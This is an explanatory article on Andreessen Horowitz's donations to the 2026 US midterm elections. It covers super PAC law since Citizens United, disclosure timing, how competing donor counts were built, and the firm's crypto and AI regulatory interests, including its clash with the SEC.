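# Andreessen Horowitz's donations to the 2026 US midterm elections

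## What is Andreessen Horowitz, and how can a firm give unlimited money to US elections?

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, is an American venture capital firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. In May 2026, The New York Times counted $115.5 million in federal donations from the firm and its founders for that year's midterm elections, making them the largest known donor at that point, according to Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor*. US law allows donations this large only through certain channels, most of which date from 2010.

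### The firm

Andreessen was already well known when the firm opened. He had co-created Mosaic, an early web browser that helped popularize the internet, and co-founded the browser company Netscape, according to the Latin Times. The firm has invested in Meta, Lyft, Airbnb, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and many other companies.

A venture capital firm mostly invests other people's money. It raises a fund from investors such as pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families, buys shares in young private companies, and hopes to sell them for far more years later, when a company lists on the stock market or a larger one buys it. The firm earns a yearly fee, customarily 2% of the money it manages, and a share of the profit, customarily 20%. Most startups return little or nothing, so the profit comes from a few big successes. a16z's *Who We Are* describes the firm's bets as "asymmetric",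 meaning that it thinks far more about how large a success could be than about how a deal might fail.

The larger the fund, the larger those successes have to be. In 2015 a rival investor told Tad Friend of The New Yorker that a16z would need a portfolio worth $240 billion to $480 billion to return five to ten times the money in its first four funds. Andreessen dismissed the calculation and told Friend that the firm was "elephant hunting." *The Power Brokers*, a friendly profile on a16z's own site, also recounts the exchange. The firm has since grown much larger, and says it managed over $100 billion as of April 30, 2026. In *About Us*, it says its latest fundraising round, over $15 billion, was more than 18% of all venture capital allocated in the United States in 2025. A fund that size does well only if some of its companies come to lead very large markets. A law that shrinks one of those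 markets can therefore cost a16z more than many failed startups would, which gives it a stronger financial interest in regulation than a small investor has.

Cryptocurrency and AI are the two markets that matter most for the firm's politics. It has invested in cryptocurrency since 2013, and its crypto arm has raised nearly $10 billion across five funds, according to The Information's *Andreessen Horowitz to Drop ‘Crypto’ From Name of Flagship Blockchain Fund* (October 2026). In August 2026, the firm raised another $1.1 billion for AI infrastructure such as chips and robots, according to *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more* (Deutscher, 2026). The Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants tighter limits on political money, names a16z and Sequoia as the major venture capital firms in AI in *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

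The firm employs legal and policy staff to help the companies it backs. Its written rule on politics is to take public positions only on issues that directly affect the creation of new companies. It gives crypto regulation and the rules for stock market listings as examples. The rule covers the firm, but Andreessen and Horowitz also donate as individuals.

### What the midterms decide

Midterm elections fall halfway through a president's four-year term. Voters choose all 435 members of the House of Representatives, about a third of the 100 senators, and many state governors and legislators. The results determine which party controls each chamber of Congress, and so which bills have a chance of passing. The 2026 midterms took place on November 3.

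Most seats are decided in two elections. Voters first pick each party's candidate in a primary, though a few states put candidates of all parties into one primary. The primary winners then face each other in the general election, which in much of the country is held months later. Many districts lean so far towards one party that its primary in effect decides who goes to Congress, so a group that wants to influence who wins such a seat has to spend its money on the primary.

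Regulators and journalists count political money by election cycle, the roughly two-year period before a federal election. For gifts to candidates, the 2025–2026 cycle ran from November 6, 2024 to November 3, 2026, according to Inside Political Law's *FEC Raises Contribution Limits for 2025-2026* (2025), while the limits that apply per calendar year took effect on January 1, 2025. News organizations can start counting on either date or on another one, so a large gift from December 2024 may appear in one total but not another.

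### From a $3,500 limit to no limit

The Federal Election Commission (FEC) is the US agency that collects and publishes reports on federal campaign money. The individual limits below come from the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025).

| Recipient | One person may give | A corporation may give |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | $3,500 per election | Nothing |
| Ordinary PAC | $5,000 a year | Nothing |
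| National party committee | $44,300 a year, plus $132,900 a year for each special account | Nothing |
| Super PAC | No limit | No limit |

The contribution limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 in all. A political action committee (PAC) is a registered group that raises and spends money on elections. An ordinary PAC collects donations of limited size and gives money to candidates. The parties' special accounts pay for conventions, headquarters buildings, and recounts and other legal disputes.

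The last row of the table exists because of two court rulings in 2010. Until then, federal law barred corporations from spending their own money on messages urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. It also barred them from funding broadcasts that merely named a candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a critical film about Hillary Clinton, then a presidential candidate, and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it free on demand just before the 2008 primaries. Fearing penalties, it sued the FEC before doing so. On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court ruled in its favor in Citizens United v. FEC and struck down the ban on corporate independent expenditures, meaning spending that openly supports or opposes a candidate without coordinating with a campaign.

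In an earlier case, Buckley v. Valeo, the Court accepted limits on gifts to candidates because a candidate might promise something in return, but it saw less danger of such a bargain when people spend money on their own messages. The majority in Citizens United went further, holding, in the FEC's summary, that independent expenditures "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption." It also rejected the argument that limits are justified because great corporate wealth distorts public debate, reasoning that the First Amendment forbids the government to restrict political speech according to the speaker's wealth. The ruling left in place the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and the disclosure rules.

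A corporation could now buy its own political ads, but it could not give millions to a separate group that bought them, because federal law still capped gifts to such groups at $5,000 a year. SpeechNow.org, an association of individuals who wanted to pool money for independent ads, challenged the cap. A district court sided with the FEC, saying that nominally independent groups with close ties to the parties could sell access to politicians and so serve as "conduits for corruption." On March 26, 2010, a federal appeals court in Washington disagreed. According to the FEC's summary of the ruling, the judges reasoned that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can gifts to a group that only spends independently.

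SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals, so its case left open whether a similar committee could also accept unlimited sums from companies and labor unions. A committee called Commonsense Ten put that question to the commission. In July 2010 the commission relied on the two rulings together to say that it could, in an advisory opinion, the FEC's *AO 2010-11* (2010). Commonsense Ten had promised not to accept money from foreign nationals, federal contractors or national banks.

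These committees are now called super PACs. They may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, but they may not give to candidates or coordinate their spending with them. So although a corporation may not give money to a candidate for Congress, it can give $10 million to a super PAC that supports that candidate. According to the FEC's *Registering as a Super PAC*, a group must register within 10 days of raising or spending more than $1,000 in a calendar year.

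The legal case for this spending depends on it actually being independent, a rule enforced by the FEC, which lacked a quorum in the summer of 2026. On June 30, the Supreme Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates. The FEC announced in *Advertising and disclaimers* that it would update its guidance once it had a quorum again.

### One $10 million gift, from the firm to the screen

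Suppose a firm gives $10 million to an imaginary super PAC called Lantern PAC on August 3, 2026. Neither organization has to disclose the donation that day.

Three weeks later, Lantern asks a television station for airtime to support a House candidate, which leaves the first public trace. Stations must post such requests in an online public file as soon as possible, including requests from outside groups whose ads deal with political matters of national importance, according to the Nevada Broadcasters Association's *Political Broadcasting Resources*. The file names Lantern as the buyer. Rival campaigns and reporters read these files closely.

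The ad first runs on September 1. A written notice appears on screen for at least four seconds, giving Lantern's full name and an address, telephone number or website, and stating that no candidate authorized the ad. A voice adds that Lantern "is responsible for the content of this advertising," but the ad never names the firm.

Lantern must then report what it spent. According to the FEC's *Independent expenditures*, a committee that spends $10,000 or more on a race has to file by the end of the second day after the ad runs, here September 3. In the last 20 days before an election, the threshold falls to $1,000 and the report is due the day after the ad runs.

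The donor's name is disclosed last. If Lantern files monthly, its report on money received in August is due on September 20, according to the FEC's *2026 Monthly reports*. The public learns that the firm gave $10 million only then, almost seven weeks after the gift and 19 days after the ad first ran. If the ad had supported a candidate in an early September primary, people would have voted without knowing who paid for it. Even the monthly report won't show that the firm paid for that ad, because Lantern keeps money from all its donors in the same account and no one can tell whose money bought which ad.

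Voters learn least about donors who give in the final weeks before an election. Super PACs had until December 3 to report money they received between October 15 and November 23, 2026, according to the FEC's *General election report notice for monthly filing PACs and parties (2026)*. A firm that gave $10 million on October 15 could therefore pay for nearly three weeks of advertising and stay unnamed until a month after the vote, even though the super PAC would report each ad purchase within a day.

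A dark money group is a nonprofit that spends on elections, or gives to super PACs, without naming its own donors, so it can keep a donor's name out of the record permanently. If the firm gives its $10 million to a nonprofit and the nonprofit gives $10 million to Lantern, Lantern truthfully reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the firm's name does not appear. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that super PACs must report their donors, but the original source of the money does not necessarily become public. The nonprofit can also buy ads itself, and must then report the spending to the FEC, but viewers and reporters may learn little beyond the nonprofit's name.

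The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favors stricter rules, found that nearly $100 million from dark money sources went into a single 2026 referendum in Virginia, on redistricting. It also points out that Citizens United does not require donors to be kept secret. Eight of the nine justices agreed in that case that the government may make political spenders disclose their donors, and reformers want Congress to do so. Until it does, any total for a firm includes only what it gave openly, so the true figure may be higher, and rankings of the largest donors include only the known ones.

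### Money given, money held and money spent

Suppose Lantern spent $2 million of the firm's $10 million on its ad, leaving $8 million in the bank. News reports might correctly give all three figures in the same week, but a reader who added them up would get $20 million from a $10 million gift. Transfers cause a similar error. If Lantern sends $3 million to a sister committee, both committees report money received, and their receipts total $13 million. Cash in hand can also include money left over from an earlier cycle.

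Double counting is also a risk with industry-wide totals. In October 2026, *Tech Influence Watch*, White's public tracker of crypto and AI money, listed $526.6 million in contributions from the two industries' companies and people, $352.2 million held by committees focused on crypto and AI, and $182.6 million spent directly on federal elections. White warns that these figures show the same money at different stages. Adding them would give $1.06 billion, about twice what the donors gave.

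Citation Needed's *Money flow*, a page of the same project, shows in an earlier snapshot from June 2026 that the industries' donors had given $387.1 million. They gave $215.8 million to the super PACs that the project tracks and $171.3 million to candidates, parties and other committees. The tracked super PACs took in another $96.1 million from other contributors, for a total of $311.9 million, and had spent $91.6 million of it, less than a third, for or against candidates.

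The $115.5 million counted for a16z and its founders is the amount they gave, some of which was still in committees' accounts in May. Super PACs combine this money with other donors' contributions, so an ad campaign by a committee that a16z helps to fund is only partly a16z's spending, and its cost cannot be added to what the firm gave.

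## How much did the firm give, and was it the largest donor?

In The New York Times's May 2026 count, as reported by the Latin Times, a16z had given $115.5 million, followed by George Soros, an investor who has long funded Democrats, at $102.9 million; Elon Musk at $85 million; and Jeff Yass, a hedge fund investor who mostly funds Republicans, at $81.8 million. The firm gave about $63 million in the whole 2024 cycle, according to BlockBeats' *a16z emerges as the largest political donor* (2026).

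Other organizations that used the same filings came within a few million dollars of the Times's total, so the amount is reliable. The firm's rank as the largest donor is less certain, because it depended on what the Times treated as one donor and when it started counting. The firm held that rank only until the autumn, when Musk's much larger gifts became public.

### Where the money went

About 84% of the $115.5 million went to two super PACs, one for each of the industries where a16z has most at stake. Leading the Future favors light regulation of AI, and Fairshake is the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. The table combines the Times's figures, as Engadget reported them, with data from two trackers of FEC filings. The figure for Leading the Future comes from Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). The figure for the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC for Republican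 Senate candidates, comes from Follow the Crypto, which tracks the crypto industry's political money. The last row is the remainder.

| Recipient | Amount | Share | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $50 million | 43.3% | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each |
| Fairshake | $47.5 million | 41.1% | The firm gave over $23 million; reports differ on the rest |
| MAGA Inc. | $12 million | 10.4% | The firm and its founders, probably half under each founder's name |
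| Senate Leadership Fund | $1.75 million | 1.5% | The firm or its partners |
| Republican National Committee | $0.9 million | 0.8% | Andreessen |
| Other committees and candidates | About $3.4 million | 2.9% | Mostly the founders |

AFP, the French news agency, later made its own count using the Times's method and got similar results. By October 21, a16z had given over $113 million, including $50 million to Leading the Future, $46.8 million to Fairshake and $12 million to MAGA Inc., according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money race*. The two counts may differ slightly on Fairshake because they handle its affiliated committees differently.

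Andreessen and Horowitz gave to the AI super PAC in their own names. Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) reported that each had given $12.5 million by the end of 2025. Together they added $25 million in the first three months of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen, Horowitz Boost AI Super PAC to Over $50 Million* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) credits the 2026 money to the firm as well as the founders, and reports that the super PAC's main committee raised nothing from anyone else in those months. However, the filings that Transformer collected show a total of $25 million from each founder and no gift from the firm. By March 31 the two had supplied about two-thirds of the $75.5 million the committee had raised.

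The firm gave money to Fairshake in two parts. It gave over $23 million to the crypto industry's super PACs on November 6, 2024, the day after the presidential election, according to Coinlive. Counting from January 1, 2025, Duong found in *Big Tech and crypto money is flooding the midterm elections* that the firm had given $74 million to the main crypto and AI committees. Subtracting the $50 million for Leading the Future leaves $24 million for Fairshake.

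It is harder to say whether the firm or its founders gave that $24 million. Ithildin's *Marc Andreessen*, a profile on an anonymous website, lists $11.9 million to Fairshake as Andreessen's personal giving. That is almost exactly half, which suggests that the filings divide a payment from the firm equally between the two founders. An anonymous site is weak evidence, but the OpenSecrets figures discussed below suggest the same thing.

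Andreessen gave $3 million of the MAGA Inc. money in spring 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. In April 2026, Follow the Crypto showed $6 million from a16z to MAGA Inc., half the Times's figure. The higher figure is more likely to be right, because AFP found it too and the OpenSecrets totals are hard to explain without it.

The $900,000 for the Republican National Committee came from a trust that Andreessen controls, according to *Profile of Crypto Billionaire Marc Andreessen* (2026) by Americans for Financial Reform. The group, where Duong works, campaigns for stricter financial regulation. One person may give a national party committee $443,000 a year, including the maximum for each of its special accounts. The $900,000 is about twice that, so it probably covers two years' limits or two people's.

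Most of the remaining gifts were small, and they went to both parties. Follow the Crypto listed $479,534 for the Senate Republicans' campaign committee, $167,950 for the House Republicans' and $188,600 for the Senate Democrats'. Candidates received a few thousand dollars at a time, among them House leaders such as the Republicans Steve Scalise and Tom Emmer and the Democrats Katherine Clark and Pete Aguilar. The tracker's items do not add up exactly to the Times's total because it also includes a16z partners whom the Times leaves out, such as Alex Rampell, who gave $250,000 to a pro-Israel super PAC in October 2025.

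### One donor or two?

*¿Cuáles son los mayores donantes de la campaña de las midterms 2026?* (Zdun and Schleifer, 2026), a Spanish-language presentation of the Times's last donor list before the vote, gives the newspaper's rules. The Times counts business partners who gave together as one donor, and does the same for married couples and affiliated organizations. The list covers contributions in FEC records from November 5, 2024, the day of the previous general election, onward. It excludes state committees that do not register with the FEC.

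In May, a16z came first only because of the rule on partners. Half of $115.5 million is just under $58 million, so neither founder alone would have come close to Musk or Yass. The Times applied the same rule to other donors. RecentlyHeard's *Meet the Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into the Midterms* (2026), a repost of the Times's list from late August, has one entry for George Soros and his son Alex, and one for Richard Uihlein, a Midwestern industrialist, and his wife Elizabeth. AFP also combined the crypto company Ripple with its co-founder Chris Larsen, and the exchange Coinbase with its chief executive, Brian Armstrong.

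Grouping the founders also fits the way they give. In March 2025, Andreessen gave Emmer's campaign $7,000, the legal maximum. Chris Dixon, a general partner at the firm, gave the same amount a day later, and Horowitz did so three days after that. Follow the Crypto repeatedly shows matching gifts made within days of each other, and the gifts of $25 million each to Leading the Future fit the same pattern. Donors whose gifts match this closely are in practice making one decision, and listing them separately would understate how much money depends on it.

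Ripple, Coinbase and Uniswap, three crypto companies in which a16z has invested, have given Fairshake over $81 million since January 2025, according to Duong. That money does not belong in a16z's total, because a stake in a company does not by itself let an investor decide what the company donates.

### The gift of November 6, 2024

A count starting on January 1, 2025, like Duong's, would leave out the Fairshake gift of November 6, 2024. The firm's total in May would then have been about $92 million, behind Soros's $102.9 million. It would have stayed first only if about $11 million or more of Soros's total had been given in the last eight weeks of 2024. It would still have been ahead of Musk and Yass, because a later start can only lower the other donors' totals. By late August, when Yass had reached $93.8 million, a16z might have been third.

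A separate Times count of Musk's donations begins in January 2025, yet its total is higher than the one in the list that begins in November 2024. The later start therefore doesn't seem to leave out any large gift.

The Times had a good reason to include the gift in the 2026 cycle. Voting was over by November 6, so the money could not have influenced the 2024 result, and the FEC starts the new cycle for gifts to candidates on that day.

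The November gift's date matters more when comparing the firm's giving with its own past. The total rose 83%, from $63 million to $115.5 million, which Americans for Financial Reform rounds up to a doubling. If the $63 million excludes the November gift, as the Times's dates imply, then counting that gift in the 2024 cycle gives about $86 million for 2024 and $92 million for 2026, a rise of less than 10%.

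Whichever date is used, the big change is in where the money went. The group reports that a16z gave Fairshake $44 million in the 2024 cycle, close to the $47.5 million the Times counts for this one. Almost all of the increase between the Times's two totals comes from the $50 million a16z gave Leading the Future, which did not exist until August 2025.

### Gifts that no count can see

The Times's ranking covers only known donors, and by September 2026 the newspaper had identified $1 billion in dark money in the midterms. Waldman (2026) writes in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms* that the true amount was surely much higher. In May, a16z led Soros by $12.6 million, but another donor could have given more than either of them secretly through a nonprofit without appearing on any list.

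Four of the top 15 donors in AFP's October count were themselves dark money nonprofits. The Republican group One Nation had given almost $138 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, more than a16z had given in total. Outsiders cannot tell whether that money came from one person or hundreds.

The firm's own total may be incomplete for the same reason. Americans for Financial Reform says that Andreessen and Horowitz together gave $25 million to the Innovation Council, a group that supports Trump's hands-off approach to technology. No other organization has confirmed the gift. If it happened, a16z's political giving comes to about $140 million, but the Times's method would not count the $25 million. The council's political arm is a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors, and Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record of it spending directly on federal elections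 or giving to a federal PAC.

### Why the Times calls a16z Republican

OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks political money, lists the two founders separately. MarketWatch's *These 10 megadonors have spent a total of $1 billion* (2026), published on October 31, shows Andreessen and Horowitz tied for sixth place. It reports that each had given $55.78 million to super PACs and other outside groups, with 12.4% going to groups that lean Republican and 0.1% to groups that lean Democratic. The Times's August list nevertheless labels them Republican.

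The OpenSecrets and Times figures are closer than they seem. The founders' totals on OpenSecrets add up to $111.56 million, and the four largest items in the table above, all gifts to super PACs, add up to $111.25 million. Nearly all of the gap between OpenSecrets and the Times's $115.5 million therefore consists of gifts to candidates and party committees, which the OpenSecrets list leaves out. The match also implies that OpenSecrets included the November 2024 gift. The founders' totals are identical to the dollar, which implies that OpenSecrets divided the firm's own money equally between them.

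The 12.4% comes almost entirely from donations to MAGA Inc. and the Senate Leadership Fund, which together received $13.75 million, or 12.3% of $111.56 million. Almost everything else went to Fairshake and Leading the Future, which support candidates from both parties, so OpenSecrets assigns that money to neither side.

The Times gives a donor a party label once the donor has given at least $10 million to committees affiliated with that party, according to Zdun and Schleifer. a16z met that threshold through its giving to MAGA Inc. alone, so its label does not depend on where the other $100 million or so went.

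The Republican label fits the firm's openly partisan donations, since OpenSecrets finds over 100 times as much for Republican-leaning groups as for Democratic-leaning ones. But the label makes party totals misleading. In the Times's last list, the top 20 donors gave $1.954 billion, 71% of it from donors labeled Republican. Ripple and Coinbase, which gave most of their money to Fairshake, are in a separate crypto category. If a16z's gifts to Fairshake and Leading the Future were also categorized separately, the Republican share would fall to about 66%. That is still a large majority, which is consistent with other evidence. Lake (2026), in *Money usually wins elections*, reports that nearly 80% of the $433 million that American billionaires had given by March 1 supported Republicans. That figure comes from Americans for Tax Fairness, a progressive advocacy group.

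Americans for Financial Reform goes further and argues that the founders' "biggest and most impactful spending" has been for Republicans and groups close to Trump. For this cycle, "biggest" is wrong, since Fairshake and Leading the Future each received about four times as much as MAGA Inc. Donation totals don't show whether the $12 million to MAGA Inc. had more effect than the $97.5 million to the other two groups.

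### How Musk overtook the firm

The firm was still first in late August, with $115.3 million. Its total had hardly changed since May because it had made its last very large gifts by the end of March, but other donors gave later. News broke on October 12 that Musk had given more than $276 million since July, according to Associated Press' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026). This included $158 million for the Senate Leadership Fund and $76 million for Musk's own super PAC, America PAC, whose spokesperson confirmed the figures.

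| Count | a16z | Other large donors | a16z's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, the Times (Latin Times) | $115.5 million | Soros $102.9 million, Musk $85 million, Yass $81.8 million | First |
| Late August, the Times (RecentlyHeard) | $115.3 million | Soros $103.7 million, Yass $93.8 million, Musk $90.5 million, the Uihleins $70 million | First |
| October 12 (Associated Press) | No new figure | Musk over $276 million since July alone | Behind Musk |
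| October 21, AFP (Hürriyet Daily News) | Over $113 million | Musk over $365 million, One Nation almost $138 million, the Uihleins over $135 million, Yass $109 million, Soros at least $102 million | Fourth |
| Gifts to October 14, the Times's last list (Zdun and Schleifer) | About $115 million, if unchanged since August | Musk $445.6 million, the Uihleins $150 million, Yass $110.4 million, Soros $103.4 million | Third at best |

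The public learned of Musk's gifts on October 12, but he must have passed a16z before then. His $158 million for the Senate Leadership Fund, which AFP dates to September, would have been enough by itself to pass the firm. The August list used the latest data available at the time, so it could not include gifts that committees had yet to report. RecentlyHeard's copy did include a warning that Musk "may just be getting started," because he had reportedly authorized at least $100 million more in spending.

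AFP's ranking includes the nonprofits. Among donors who gave their own money openly, a16z was third in October, behind Musk and the Uihleins. It was a few million dollars ahead of Yass. Musk's $445.6 million was almost four times what a16z had given, and the Uihleins had nearly doubled their total since late August.

Reported totals vary even more for Musk than for the firm. AFP reported $365 million and the Times $445.6 million, probably because AFP finished its count on October 21, before committees had reported on the first two weeks of that month. Ten days later, OpenSecrets put his total at $445.5 million.

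The highest figure for Musk's donations, $474 million, comes from a wider count by the Times, which covers gifts to state as well as federal groups since January 1, 2025. The Times used FEC records, state records and Internal Revenue Service filings, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘I’ve done enough’: Musk’s midterm donations hit a record $474M*. About $216 million went to America PAC, $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, $30 million to the main super PAC for House Republicans, $44 million to other Republican groups and candidates, and $16 million to state efforts in Michigan, Texas and Wisconsin.

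State efforts therefore explain $16 million of the $28 million difference between the two Times totals. The rest probably went to political groups that report to the IRS instead of the FEC. The $445.6 million figure is the right one to compare with a16z's total, because both cover only federal donations. Both of Musk's totals are almost certainly too low, because he also gave dark money this cycle and the federal records stop on October 14, nearly three weeks before the vote.

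### What is new about such a donor

A donation of this size is not a record for a midterm. Soros gave $128 million in the 2022 cycle, almost twice as much as the next donor, hedge fund manager Kenneth Griffin, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A half billion dollars of influence*. Nearly all of it was a single $125 million gift to a super PAC, which Soros described as a "long-term investment" for later elections as well. A donor's total for one cycle can therefore include money for the next, and this may also be true of a16z's early gift to Fairshake.

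The change is very large, though, compared with the years just after the 2010 court rulings. By October 2014, the top donor to that year's midterms was Tom Steyer, a hedge fund founder who had given $20.5 million, according to Fortune (2014). In 2018, Good Morning America reported that Richard Uihlein was leading that year's cycle with $25.3 million so far, and that the five largest donors of the 2014 cycle had given nearly $135 million in total. Without adjusting for inflation, a16z alone has given about 85% of that 2014 total.

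A few donors supplied much of the money in midterm elections well before a16z joined them. In 2010, the top 0.26% of donors gave 68% of all individual contributions, according to Fortune, citing the Center for Responsive Politics (now OpenSecrets). In 2022, the 100 largest donors spent 60% more than all donors who gave $200 or less combined, according to the Brennan Center's *Billionaires Provided 15 Percent of Funding for the Midterms* (2022).

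*Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026), a Brennan Center analysis, compares the 40 largest donors in each midterm since Citizens United. The top donors now give more, favor Republicans more and disclose less about where the money comes from. New industries such as crypto have risen quickly, while older groups such as organized labor have disappeared from the top 40.

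The firm fits some parts of this description better than others. It gave far more than the leading donors of 2014, and it represents one of the rising industries. It doesn't fit the trend towards secrecy, since it ranked so high only because it gave so much openly. It supported Republicans, but that support makes up a small part of the total.

Most of the other donors near the top followed the more conventional pattern of giving to one political side. Steyer gave all his money in 2014 to the liberal side, and Uihlein and Musk gave all their outside-group money in 2026 to the Republican side. The founders gave about seven-eighths of their outside-group money to groups that OpenSecrets assigns to neither party, each focused on the regulation of one industry. Ripple ($73.1 million in the Times's last list) and Coinbase ($55.3 million) gave in much the same way.

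Labor unions that topped the donor list in earlier elections were also economic interests trying to influence particular laws. But unions collect their money from large numbers of members, while almost all of the $115.5 million came from a16z and its two founders.

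## Why did the firm start with cryptocurrency?

Cryptocurrency was the first market in which a16z had billions of dollars at stake while a federal regulator argued in court that companies like those in the firm's portfolio were breaking the law. The firm began making large political donations in December 2023, and most of its early money went to Fairshake.

### What the firm had at stake

The firm's crypto arm raised its first fund, of $350 million, in 2018 and another of $4.5 billion in 2022 (Weiss, 2026, *Andreessen Horowitz’s crypto arm raises $2.2 billion for fifth venture fund*). By 2022, the firm had already had a major success with Coinbase. When the exchange listed on the stock market in April 2021, Andreessen and the firm together held about 29.5 million shares (Morris, 2021, *The people making millions—and billions—from Coinbase’s stock market debut*). The shares closed that day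 at $328.28 (Fox Business, *Coinbase CEO nets $13B after direct listing*), so the stake was worth about $9.7 billion, roughly what the crypto arm has raised from investors in its whole history.

Chris Dixon, who runs the crypto arm, had predicted that blockchains, shared databases that no single company controls, would lead to a decentralized internet. Weiss notes that many of the arm's best investments turned out to be in finance instead, including the exchange Uniswap and Anchorage Digital, which stores crypto for its clients. Companies that provide these services for stocks and bonds must follow strict federal rules, so the value of a16z's holdings depended heavily on whether the same rules applied to crypto.

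The reason was the legal question of whether a crypto token is a "security." Under the Howey test, which the Supreme Court set out in 1946, a sale counts as a security if buyers put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from other people's work. Anyone selling a security to the public must normally register it and publish information about the business, and an exchange where securities trade must register too. If most tokens are securities, a large part of Coinbase's business was illegal.

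Venture firms have another interest in the answer because, as Americans for Financial Reform points out, they often get early access to a company's tokens on favorable terms. The group argues that this encourages firms to rush products to market, where ordinary buyers bear the losses.

### The quarrel with the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces these rules. Gary Gensler, whom President Biden appointed, became its chair in April 2021. On June 6, 2023, the commission sued Coinbase for operating as an exchange, a broker and a clearing agency without registering as any of them. Gensler argued that other securities markets keep these functions separate, and that combining them deprived investors of protection against fraud and conflicts of interest (SEC, 2023). The commission dropped the case in February 2025, a month after Gensler left, according to records collected by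 NYU Law.

The industry complained that the SEC sued companies instead of writing rules they could follow. In a16z crypto's *A long-term view of crypto policy*, Dixon called the enforcement arbitrary and wrote that crypto was asking Washington for rules, while other industries ask it to remove them. Gensler and his enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, replied that the rules already existed. Grewal said crypto companies simply wanted different rules from those that apply to everyone else.

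Cornerstone Research's *SEC Cryptocurrency Enforcement*, which counts the commission's cases through 2024, has evidence for each side. The SEC brought 125 crypto cases under Gensler, compared with 70 under his predecessor, Jay Clayton, who served about as long. But two-thirds of Gensler's cases alleged fraud, which would be illegal under any set of rules. The complaint that the law was unclear applies best to the other 42.

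The law was unclear in some of those cases. In July 2023, a federal judge ruled that Ripple had broken securities law by selling its token, XRP, to institutions, but not by selling it on public exchanges. The SEC's commissioners also disagreed. One of them, Hester Peirce, said in 2024 that the agency had left the industry in uncertainty for years, so that "the bold were punished, and the timid never even tried."

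Horowitz described the conflict as an attack on his own portfolio. He said the SEC had "sued, I think, over 30 of our companies," according to DL News' *A16z founders tout Trump’s crypto cred in endorsement*. That number is hard to reconcile with Cornerstone Research's count, which includes only 42 cases without fraud allegations, even though one case can name several companies. Horowitz may have been including investigations and formal warnings.

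The crackdown also began before Biden took office. The SEC sued Ripple under Clayton, whom Donald Trump had appointed. Trump had opposed crypto and changed his position only during the 2024 campaign, as Quartz noted. The crackdown grew after November 2022, when the collapse of the exchange FTX exposed a huge fraud by its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried.

### A pledge to judge candidates on technology alone

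Horowitz (2023) announced in *Politics and the Future* on December 14, 2023, that the firm would get involved in politics "for the first time." He called its partners "non-partisan, one issue voters" who would support candidates who favored new technology and oppose those who wanted to "choke off" important technologies. He named AI, crypto and biology as the fields that mattered most, and said startups needed a voice in Washington because large technology companies already had one there.

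The firm had been preparing for months. It had hired Republican and Democratic consultants and held fundraisers at its offices, according to a Puck article quoted in *What Marc Andreessen's 'spirit walk' means for crypto* (Roberts, 2024). In the second half of 2023, Andreessen, Horowitz and Dixon had personally given the legal maximum to several Democrats who favored crypto, including Representative Ritchie Torres and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand. There was also a fundraiser for Emmer, the House Republican.

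A week after Horowitz's post, the firm announced its first gift to Fairshake. a16z crypto's *Contributing to the Fairshake PAC* explained the gift by saying that the only way to counter the lobbies of big banks and big technology companies was to show that crypto "can be a force, too." The firm gave another $25 million in May 2024, bringing its total to $47 million.

Many reports credited this money to the founders personally. For example, Blockworks' *A16z backs crypto super PACs with $25M donation* said they gave Fairshake $19 million "under their own names" in 2023. The firm says this is a mistake. When a company like a16z gives, the filing also lists its owners in "memo items," and databases can display these as additional personal gifts. FEC records support the firm's account. According to Chapman and Allison (2024), in *Andreessen Horowitz founders the latest to stake Trump*, the records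 show $44 million from AH Capital Management, the firm's legal name, with half attributed to each founder. The other $3 million went to Fairshake's affiliates.

Sludge's *Crypto, AI and AIPAC Set to Smash Super PAC Spending Records* (2026) names the firm as the source of the $24 million that Fairshake received in the second half of 2025. All or nearly all of the $47.5 million in the Times's count for the 2026 cycle therefore also seems to have come from the firm.

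### Why the founders backed Trump

On July 16, 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in a 90-minute podcast. Both said they had long been Democrats. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that they gave three main reasons: taxes, AI and crypto.

Andreessen called the Biden administration's proposed 25% tax on unrealized gains "the final straw." It would have taxed people with more than $100 million on increases in the value of things they owned but had not sold. A startup founder can be worth that much on paper and have little cash. Andreessen argued that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies to pay the tax, which would make starting a company pointless and end venture capital. The firm's founders also objected to Biden's executive order on powerful computers, which they thought would leave a few large companies in control of AI.

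Crypto seems to have made Andreessen and Horowitz angriest. Axios' *Crypto VCs split on the election* (2024) judged crypto the grievance they took most personally, and Horowitz called it "probably the most emotional topic." Andreessen spoke of a "brutal assault on a nascent industry" and said it had been impossible to make progress with the White House. Biden had recently vetoed a measure to overturn SEC guidance on storing customers' crypto, even though some Democratic senators had voted for it. The Republican platform promised to end the "crypto crackdown."

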